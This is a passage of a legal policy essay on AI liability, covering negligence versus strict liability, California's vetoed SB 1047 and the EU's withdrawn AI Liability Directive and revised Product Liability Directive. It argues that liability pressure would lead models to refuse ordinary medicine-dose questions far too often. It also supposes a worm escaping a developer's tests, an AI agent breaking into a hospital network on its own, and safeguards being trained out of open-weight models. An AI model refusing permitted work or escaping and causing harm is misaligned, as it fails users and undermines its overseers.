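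Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives in this situation. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. Under strict liability, it loses all its assets if the catastrophe happens, which gives the following figures.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus developer's expected payment | Price plus society's expected loss |
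|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme because it costs the developer least overall. If courts instead apply negligence and clear any developer with the advanced programme, the developer can pay $50 million for that programme and owe nothing after a catastrophe. That is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay, and the switch cuts society's expected loss by almost half. Victims would get nothing if the catastrophe still happened, but under strict liability they would share only $5 billion in compensation for a $200 billion loss.

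Negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not solve it. Ramakrishnan believes it also gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which is by far the best for society, but on his own figures the incentive is too small. The programme costs $200 million, and a developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million, so the threat of damages alone cannot make the programme worth buying.

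Any form of liability can also backfire after a first disaster. A developer that expects pending lawsuits to bankrupt it has little more to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it might rush out riskier products to try to earn enough to survive.

#### Would strict liability slow useful work?

Developers that must pay for all the harm their models cause, but do not collect all the benefits, may hold back work that does more good than harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer liable whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm will probably make its model refuse such questions far too often. He thinks exposure to lawsuits has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market in the same way.

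Weil replies that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer will block answers that might lead to a lawsuit. He thinks only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change that, and he doubts any government could run one.

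He seems right about everyday questions. His argument is much weaker for pathogen design, because very few people lose anything if a model refuses to help with it. Software flaws are a harder case, because a freely downloadable model that finds them might enable some attacks and still help defenders more than attackers. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm.

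### Proving causation and keeping records

Weil sees a serious obstacle in requiring victims to prove that a test the developer skipped would have prevented their injury, because nobody can trace the cause through an opaque model. Strict liability removes this requirement, since victims don't have to connect the harm to a careless act.

Ramakrishnan responds that courts already help plaintiffs in this position. If a manufacturer failed to give a warning, for example, courts often presume that the user would have heeded it. In a 1962 case, a sailor went overboard, and the captain decided against a search because by then nobody had seen the man for over five hours. A federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages without proof that a search would have saved him. Such leniency often depends on strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan speculates that under strict liability, judges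 who heard no such evidence might dismiss more cases for lack of proof.

Under both strict liability and negligence, the victim of a cyberattack has to show which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs, but it cannot log what people do with copies they have downloaded. Victims could therefore less easily trace harm to a developer that offers its model for download, so strict liability would give developers a reason to choose this more dangerous form of release. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, developers would also have to consider that a jury might find the open release careless.

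Developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves is harder to deal with. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures might replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks, so that plaintiffs would no longer need a company's records to prove fault. Ramakrishnan expects this to help only partly, since the same records could still prove causation or persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Weil's scheme could make the problem worse, because juries would have to decide how likely the developer should have thought a catastrophe was, and an engineer's memo putting the chance at 1 in 10,000 could determine the size of the award.

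Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could reverse this incentive by imposing extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or to disclose it. If a developer caused a catastrophe without having hired independent investigators, its directors and officers could be personally liable. They could not pay for a catastrophe either, but they would risk losing their own money as well as the company's.

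He doubts that even these measures would be enough. In September 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026, with highly dangerous capabilities emerging, he considered regulation urgent.

Weil still wanted liability at the centre of AI policy, but he did not want to leave it to judges, who cannot announce a rule until a suitable case arrives. If AI advanced very quickly, a catastrophe could come before the first verdict. A legislature could set the rules in advance and require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would give developers a reason to be more careful from the day the law passed.

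## California's SB 1047 and its veto, February to September 2024

California's legislature tried to set such rules in advance. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, and both houses passed it at the end of August. The bill would have required developers to do safety work before releasing a very large model, and let the state sue them if they did it carelessly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

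### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the numbers of operations, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

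No existing model had reached the $100 million mark, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the required computing power. The bill would have applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters.

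Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
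- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Under the third category, no one would have had to decide whether a machine can intend anything, because the test was what the act would have been if a human had done it. This category would probably have covered the worm that escapes from a developer's own tests, if the damage was large enough. The second would arguably have covered an attack that froze a payment system for a week, even though many victims of purely financial loss have no claim in negligence.

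The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft had a much wider exception, for anything about as easy to do without the model. The privacy committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the maker could have stabbed people just as easily without the robot.

### What a developer had to do

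The bill required the developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the protections, the tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a redacted copy. California's Attorney General could ask for the full version.

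A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. These duties would have covered even a model that its developer had never sold, which product liability may not reach.

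From 2026, the bill would have required a yearly independent audit of compliance and an annual statement to the Attorney General, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. Auditors could have criticised a company's precautions but could not have blocked a release.

### Who could sue, and for what

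Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for the harm its violations caused. The bill gave victims no new right to sue AI companies, although many people believed it did. The only private remedy was for employees, who could ask a court for a temporary order if a company punished or silenced them for reporting a danger.

A case under the bill would have gone roughly like this. A developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a model. The developer's protocol requires a test of whether the model helps with cyberattacks, but managers skip it to meet a launch date. Criminals then use the model to attack a water company and cause $600 million in damage.

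1. **Violation.** The Attorney General shows that the developer broke its own protocol and failed to take reasonable care. The court considers the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. None of these settles the question. A developer that followed a good protocol would have strong evidence in its favour, but no safe harbour.
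2. **Harm or threat.** To obtain a civil penalty, the Attorney General must also show that the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm need not reach $500 million. That figure describes the danger developers had to guard against and sets no minimum for a fine.
3. **Penalty.** The court can fine the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power, here $20 million. For a later violation the limit is 30 per cent, or $60 million.
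4. **Other remedies.** The court can award damages, legal fees and, under California's ordinary rules, punitive damages. It can also order the developer to stop what it is doing.

The fines were small compared with the harms. A developer that had spent just over $100 million on computing power risked a first fine of about $10 million, or 2 per cent of the smallest financial loss that counted as critical. If the chance of an accident was 1 in 1,000, the fine would have added only $10,000 to the company's expected costs. Fines for imminent threats might have mattered more, because near misses are more common than disasters. These fines somewhat resembled the awards Weil wanted after warning shots, except that their size depended on the model's training cost rather than the danger it had created.

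Damages could be much larger, since the bill did not cap them. But the bill required no insurance and set up no compensation fund, so the judgment-proof problem remained. It did make it harder for developers to avoid paying. It voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and it let courts make affiliated companies pay if the group had unreasonably arranged its structure to escape liability.

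It is not clear how much of this money would have reached victims. Fines would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund. According to the privacy committee's summary, the June version provided damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final text said only "monetary damages".

Victims would therefore have relied mainly on existing law, above all the negligence rule in section 1714 of California's Civil Code. SB 1047 expressly preserved existing rights and remedies. The water company could have sued for negligence and claimed its whole loss, whether or not the Attorney General acted.

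The bill would have made that suit easier to win. The water company could have read the published protocol before suing and demanded the test records and full audit report afterwards. A breach of the statute would also have been strong evidence of negligence.

The bill came close to the scientists' first request, to clarify how existing liability law applies to frontier developers. It did not adopt the stricter reading of their second request, so a developer whose careful tests had missed a danger would not have been liable merely because its safety claims proved false.

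### How the amendments changed the bill

Until June, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities, which it had to determine before training. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The privacy committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption, so every covered model would need a protocol and a risk assessment. It also made audits mandatory.

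Wiener made the most important changes on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly's Appropriations Committee.

| | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or with an imminent threat |
| Basis for fines | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Cost of the computing power for training |
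| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, under a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuner becomes the developer | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million |
| Audits | Certificate needed before release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026, no certificate |

The change of standard mattered most for unexpected behaviour. A developer might run the best tests available, find nothing and release a model that later turns out to be able to design a pathogen. The state could have argued under the June wording that tests which missed the danger gave no real assurance, but under the final wording the developer would have had a good defence, because it had done what a careful company would do. The practical difference may have been modest, since even the June wording required only "reasonable" assurance. But courts have long experience with reasonable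 care and would have had to work out what "reasonable assurance" meant.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was one of the bill's three sponsors, gave a similar explanation in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He said the new wording reflected that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He attributed the amendments to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

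Many of them followed a letter of 23 July in which Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood. The company objected to fines before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and the first attempt to apply it to a product uncovered many ambiguities. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and the state mainly to check that they were honest about them. A developer would share liability if its poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

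Anthropic argued that this approach should appeal even to people who doubted the risk, since they could decline to take precautions "at their own peril". This argument is weak because most of the risk would fall on other people.

Wiener accepted part of the plan. He dropped the Frontier Model Division, limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, made the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care, and removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the requirement that computing providers check who their largest customers were. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm.

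On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the company's proposal. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought that developers should be honest about their protocols, and that tying their liability to the quality of those protocols would encourage them to write good ones. It still worried about court orders issued before any harm occurred and about how the state would regulate auditors.

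### Supporters and opponents

Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, supported the bill. In early August they and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig sent California's leaders a letter calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Bengio also argued in Fortune that companies should not grade their own safety work, since society does not allow this for medicines or aircraft. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the senator's office, Hinton said that nobody, including him, had predicted how far AI would come. He wanted "legislation with real teeth" and considered California, where the technology had taken off, a natural place to start.

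Other prominent computer scientists opposed the bill. Andrew Ng again argued for regulating applications instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned, also in Fortune, that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would discourage people from building on open models. The August amendments, made after she wrote, partly addressed her first objection by requiring only reasonable care. The June amendments had already limited the kill switch requirement to copies under the developer's control.

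Most large developers opposed the bill too. ThePrint reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and said the bill created an uncertain legal environment. Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Anthropic agreed that federal law might be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Several Democratic members of Congress from California also objected, including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both in its letter to Newsom. Lofgren thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes rather than harms already apparent, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Khanna feared it would hurt small businesses and individual entrepreneurs. His concern is hard to reconcile with the bill's $100 million threshold,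 unless those businesses depended on large open models that developers would stop releasing. In a letter on 19 August, after the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### Open-weight models and other people's changes

The dispute over open models was partly a misunderstanding. Early drafts seemed to require developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models, even downloaded ones. The final bill required this only for copies the developer controlled, and the privacy committee assured open-source programmers that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

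Under SB 1047, a developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies on other people's computers. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company that published its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do to the model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers' liability too narrowly when it said they would be liable for harm from models "they directly control".

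Only the original developer had duties for a fine-tuned model unless another company did enough fine-tuning to pass both thresholds, in which case that company became the developer of the result and took on the duties itself. The privacy committee doubted that this was workable. According to leaked figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after only 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that total. The bill set its threshold for fine-tuning at nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered in the first place. Between those two amounts, a stranger could change the model in almost any way, and the committee questioned whether the original developer could guarantee safety against all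 such changes.

The August amendments eased the problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care instead of providing assurance. They also limited the harm that counted to harm the developer had caused or "materially enabled" by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. But if training such a model costs over $100 million and altering a free one costs a few thousand, releasing the free one has plainly helped the criminal.

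Read literally, the final text had a potentially troublesome drafting flaw: it counted a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less. A defence lawyer would have argued that copies fine-tuned for less fell outside the bill, and the Attorney General would have answered that the original model had still materially enabled the harm.

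The California Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. Anthropic gave the best reply in its July letter. It argued that courts rightly do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist plans an attack on its machine, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse. This reply works better for models that run on the developer's own servers. If users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, teaching it to refuse offers little protection, and the main precaution left is to withhold the weights.

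The bill might therefore have stopped the release of some open models, as its opponents feared, but only those for which no reasonable safeguard could reduce the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm to an acceptable level. A court could find the same release careless under ordinary negligence law. SB 1047 would have made the duty explicit and let the state enforce it before a disaster, which could have greatly affected a developer's decision about whether to publish its weights.

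### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported a count of 41 to 9 that evening, a bare majority of the 80 seats, and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The final count was 48 to 16. The counts differ because members can add or change their votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 votes to 9.

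In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state should leave regulation to the federal government. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

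He was right that the trigger would become outdated. The privacy committee had also noted that better training data and methods might one day make a model below the threshold capable of critical harm. The cost test was worse than the operations test. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the limit, and still spend no more than $100 million, which would leave its model outside the bill. From 2027, the state agency could lower the operations threshold, but only the legislature could lower the cost threshold.

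Wiener told a committee that he was concerned only with the very largest models, CalMatters reported. The $100 million cost test served to reassure start-ups and universities that the bill would not cover them. If it had covered small, specialised models, it would have applied to many of these organisations. Newsom worried about burdening innovation and about missing dangerous small models, but he did not explain how a law could avoid both problems.

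It is also hard to regulate a model by its "actual risks" from the start, because somebody has to test it first. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 1047 used size to decide which developers had to run tests, and how much care was reasonable then depended on the risks they found. The developer of a large model that turned out to be harmless would still have needed a protocol, an audit and an annual statement, at a real cost, though a small one compared with $100 million of computing.

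Newsom also suggested considering where people use a system. This makes sense for software that screens job applicants or sets bail. But a law based only on the setting would not address the danger of someone using an ordinary chat assistant to make a virus, which comes from the information the model can provide.

Newsom's argument was a good reason to amend the bill but a weaker one to veto it, because the veto left large models as unregulated as small ones. An amendment could have added a test based on dangerous capabilities, for instance, or let the agency adjust the cost threshold. Newsom promised to work with the legislature on another approach, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

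Newsom's veto message did not object to holding developers liable, and it called for "severe consequences for bad actors". Negligence law continued to apply to every model, whatever its size or cost. A Californian injured by one could still sue, but would not have the protocols, audits and test records that the bill would have required to help prove the case.

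## The EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025

On 28 September 2022, sixteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive*, which would have changed the rules of proof to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their case. The Commission drafts EU laws, which usually need the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Neither had voted on the proposal by February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw it.

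The Commission's aims were largely commercial. In a 2020 survey, 43 per cent of companies that planned to use AI but were not yet using it named liability as an obstacle. The Commission hoped that clearer rules and better protection for victims would make people trust AI more, and estimated that this would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market.

Parliament had asked for something stronger in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German conservative, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation considered this disproportionate. The Commission also thought that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available, so it planned to act in two stages. The first would only make fault easier to prove. In the second, five years after the member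 states' deadline for transposing the directive, the Commission would review whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance. If the EU had adopted the directive in 2024, that review would have been due in about 2031.

The first stage would have left national fault law, the European counterpart of negligence, in place. Each state would have kept its own definition of fault and list of losses that qualify for compensation, and could have kept any rule more favorable to victims. People and companies could have used the new rules of proof against both developers and deployers.

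### How the two tools would have worked

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) mentions a delivery-drone operator that ignores the instructions for use. Suppose AI software steers such a drone, and the manufacturer's instructions allow flights only within a mapped area. The operator sends the drone outside that area, where it hits a pedestrian and breaks her hip. Suppose also that the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, which the Commission proposed in 2021.

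The pedestrian can easily prove her injury, but the company holds the flight records she needs to prove fault and causation.

**Disclosure of evidence** was the first tool. If the delivery company had refused the pedestrian's request for its records, she could have gone to a court before filing a claim for damages, as long as she had enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could have ordered the company to hand over what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. Once she had sued, the court could also have ordered the manufacturer to produce records she had been unable to get from the delivery company.

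If the delivery company defied an order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed what the records were meant to prove, in this case that the company had broken its duty to stay inside the mapped area. The company could still have produced evidence to the contrary.

The second measure was the **presumption of causation**. Suppose the records show that the drone left the area, but the company replies that the software might have made the same mistake anywhere. Without the directive, the pedestrian might need an expert to explain how unfamiliar surroundings led the software to steer the drone into her.

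The directive divided causation into two links. One runs from the company's fault to the system's output, which here is the steering decision, and the other from the output to the injury. The court would have presumed the first link if two conditions held:

- the company had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.

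The Commission gave operating a system outside its permitted area as an example of a breach that meets the second condition, and failing to file paperwork as an example of one that does not. The pedestrian would still have had to prove the second link, which is simple when a drone has flown into someone. The company could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its breach could not have caused the collision, for example because a broken sensor would have sent the drone off course wherever it flew.

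If she had sued the manufacturer instead, only breaches of certain AI Act duties would have counted toward the presumption, such as those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For high-risk systems, the court could not have applied the presumption if the defendant showed that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. This would have given companies a reason to share their records. For other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

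### Why it would have done less after a catastrophe

The directive's tools were poorly suited to frontier models. Suppose a novice made a virus with the help of an ordinary chat assistant, and the victims sued the assistant's developer. They could have used the directive to obtain the developer's test records only if the assistant counted as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety component, so a general assistant would normally not qualify.

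The drafters limited disclosure to high-risk systems because the AI Act, as first proposed, required detailed records only for those. The final Act of 2024 also requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models, which removed much of the reason for the limit.

The second obstacle was recital 15 in the directive's preamble, which excluded damage that a person causes after an AI system has merely supplied information or advice. The drafters reasoned that such damage can be traced to the human act, so AI makes causation no harder to prove. That holds for a claim against the person who acted, but a claim against the developer still depends on whether a missing safeguard led the model to give the dangerous answer. The presumption was meant for this kind of link.

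In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone criticises the exclusion because people often follow an AI system's recommendation without checking it. Frattone suggests that courts could have narrowed it by borrowing from an EU ruling on credit scores. If a score largely determined a bank's decision, it is hard to say that a human assessment caused the harm. This reasoning would help a rejected borrower more than the victims of an epidemic started with a model's instructions, because the criminal who used those instructions chose to do harm.

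The directive would have better suited a case in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's network on its own, because the agent's output would have caused the damage directly. The hospital could have asked the court to presume that the developer's carelessness led to the agent's behaviour, but it would still have had to prove the carelessness, probably without the directive's help in getting records. The directive's first stage also did not require insurance, so it would not have helped victims of a developer that could not pay.

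### The Parliament's studies

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act. Its legal affairs committee, where Voss was the rapporteur (the member who leads work on a bill), then commissioned a study of the Commission's analysis. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had considered too few options and that its comparison of costs and benefits was too short, particularly for strict liability.

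Hacker recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software in general. He also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, and proposed replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so it leaves less room for national differences.

The second study appeared in July 2025, five months after the Commission announced the withdrawal. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, was much harsher about the design. He argued that victims would have to prove so much before the presumption applied that it would be of little use to them. The directive would also have had to work with 27 bodies of fault law and would have left much to the judgement of national courts. He expected judges to turn to strict liability rules in their national law instead,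 and the directive to fall largely out of use.

Bertolini compared four options.

| Option | His assessment |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the directive | Bad: member states would adopt different rules |
| Keep it unchanged | Worse: the same differences, and an obstacle to better law later |
| Add an EU fault rule for high-risk AI | An acceptable improvement |
| Replace it with strict liability for high-risk AI | Best |

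Under his preferred option, the victim would claim from a single operator, similar to the one the European expert group had suggested in 2019. Nobody would have to prove fault, so disclosure orders and presumptions would be largely unnecessary. The operator could insure itself, include the cost in its prices and recover money from other companies in the supply chain.

His claim that the unchanged directive would have been worse than nothing is doubtful. Victims could still have relied on any national rule that suited them better, so few would have been worse off. The directive also scheduled a review of strict liability, though legislators might well have treated the subject as closed until the review.

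Bertolini wanted strict liability mainly to compensate victims. He found no evidence that the EU's 1985 product liability rules had made companies invest more in safety, and gave more credit to safety regulation and reputation. This counts against Weil's expectation that liability would prevent disasters. But Bertolini also reported that few victims had sued under those rules and fewer had won, so companies seldom had to pay and the rules were a poor test of deterrence. His scheme had a more serious limitation for catastrophic harm, because it covered only high-risk systems. Unless legislators changed that category, the scheme would have missed the chat assistant, as the directive did.

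### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, the European Commission adopted its work programme for the year and listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw within six months. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason in the *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose "another type of approach".

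Voss had begun consulting industry only that month. *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and predicted a "Wild West" that would benefit only large technology companies. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes him as saying that the Commission had probably given in to industry lobbyists. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, welcomed the withdrawal and wanted the Commission to simplify digital rules further.

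Consumer groups sided with Voss. In *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025), the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC argued that people who use AI need to know someone will be held responsible when things go wrong. BEUC, Mozilla and four other organisations then signed CDT Europe's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). They conceded that the proposal could be improved and asked for new rules that would at least include liability without fault.

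Some observers attributed the withdrawal to American pressure, because US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Frattone thought this might have contributed but noted that the proposal's prospects were already poor. A Commission official told Parliament's internal market committee a week later that the main reason was the difficulty of the proposal itself.

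That committee gave the Commission some support in May 2025, when it called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* lists the European People's Party, Voss's own political group, among the directive's opponents. Agreement was therefore unlikely, but the institutions had hardly tried to reach one. They had spent much of the time waiting for the AI Act, discussions in the Council were still preliminary, and Parliament had planned its final vote for February 2026.

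The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. Its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), a notice in the EU's Official Journal of 6 October 2025, made it formal. The outcome had not been certain in February, when Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told journalists that Parliament and the Council could still persuade the Commission to keep a proposal if they committed to serious work on it. The October notice does not include a 2008 proposal on equal treatment, which the February list had also marked as having no foreseeable agreement.

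### Was the directive redundant?

Industry argued that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on the same day and the EU adopted in 2024, already covered the problem, since it applies to software. The AI Act, for its part, provides for fines and lets people complain to regulators, but does not compensate them. The withdrawn directive would have helped with several kinds of claim that these two laws leave out:

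- **Claims against deployers.** CDT Europe and its co-signatories pointed out that the product rules do not allow claims against a bank, insurer or public body that uses another company's system. The injured pedestrian has the same problem if the drone was sound and the delivery company misused it.
- **Damage to business property.** The product rules exclude property in commercial use, according to Verfassungsblog, so a hospital or water company could not use them to claim for ruined equipment.
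- **Purely financial loss**, in countries whose fault law compensates it.
- **Discrimination and violations of privacy or dignity.** Here the gap is smaller, because EU equality and data protection laws have some rules of their own on compensation and proof.
- **Evidence before a lawsuit.** The product rules provide for disclosure only once a claim is in court.

The directive was therefore not redundant. For catastrophic harm, the exclusion of business property matters most, because organisations own much of what an attack on a power grid or a hospital system would destroy. Victims in all these cases can still sue under national fault law, but without the help the directive would have given them in proving their claims.

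How much this matters depends on the country. The lawyer Peter Craddock told IAPP that national differences do not usually change outcomes massively. But differences over evidence can be large. In 2014, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

Both sides also claimed to be preventing fragmentation. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to different rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, since the directive set only minimum rules and left each state to define fault. But withdrawing it leaves the states with even less in common. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that companies now face a more complicated set of 27 national regimes. Virkkunen's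 objection is a better argument for the regulation Hacker proposed than for having no EU law on the subject.

An attempt to revive the directive began before the Commission formally withdrew it. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* presented Bertolini's study as part of that attempt, but the study gives his own opinion and Parliament has not adopted it as a position. Parliament cannot restart the process alone. It can ask the Commission for a new proposal, as it did in 2020, but the Commission may decline or propose something weaker, as it did in 2022.

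## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024 to December 2026

The European Commission made two liability proposals in September 2022, and one became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces rules from 1985 and keeps their principle that the manufacturer of a defective product pays for certain kinds of harm, whether or not it was careless. The EU adopted the directive on 23 October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues observe in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (2026) that the EU has no general liability regime for AI. The Commission has withdrawn its other proposal, which was based on fault, so people injured by an AI system would look first to this directive.

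### Software as a product

Lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules covered software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new definition of a product expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the provider's servers. Anyone who develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. American courts are still working out case by case whether product liability covers software.

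Information, however, is not a product under the directive, whose preamble gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples. A developer sued over a chatbot's dangerous advice could argue that the advice was information too. The victim would answer that the defective product was the software that wrote it. This difficulty does not arise when an AI agent shuts down a computer, because the harm comes from running the software.

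Software stays under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, whereas a kettle normally leaves its manufacturer's control when it goes on sale. During that time, the software manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise from updates, from machine learning, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It isn't liable if the owner failed to install an update it supplied. A model that runs on the developer's own servers never leaves the developer's control.

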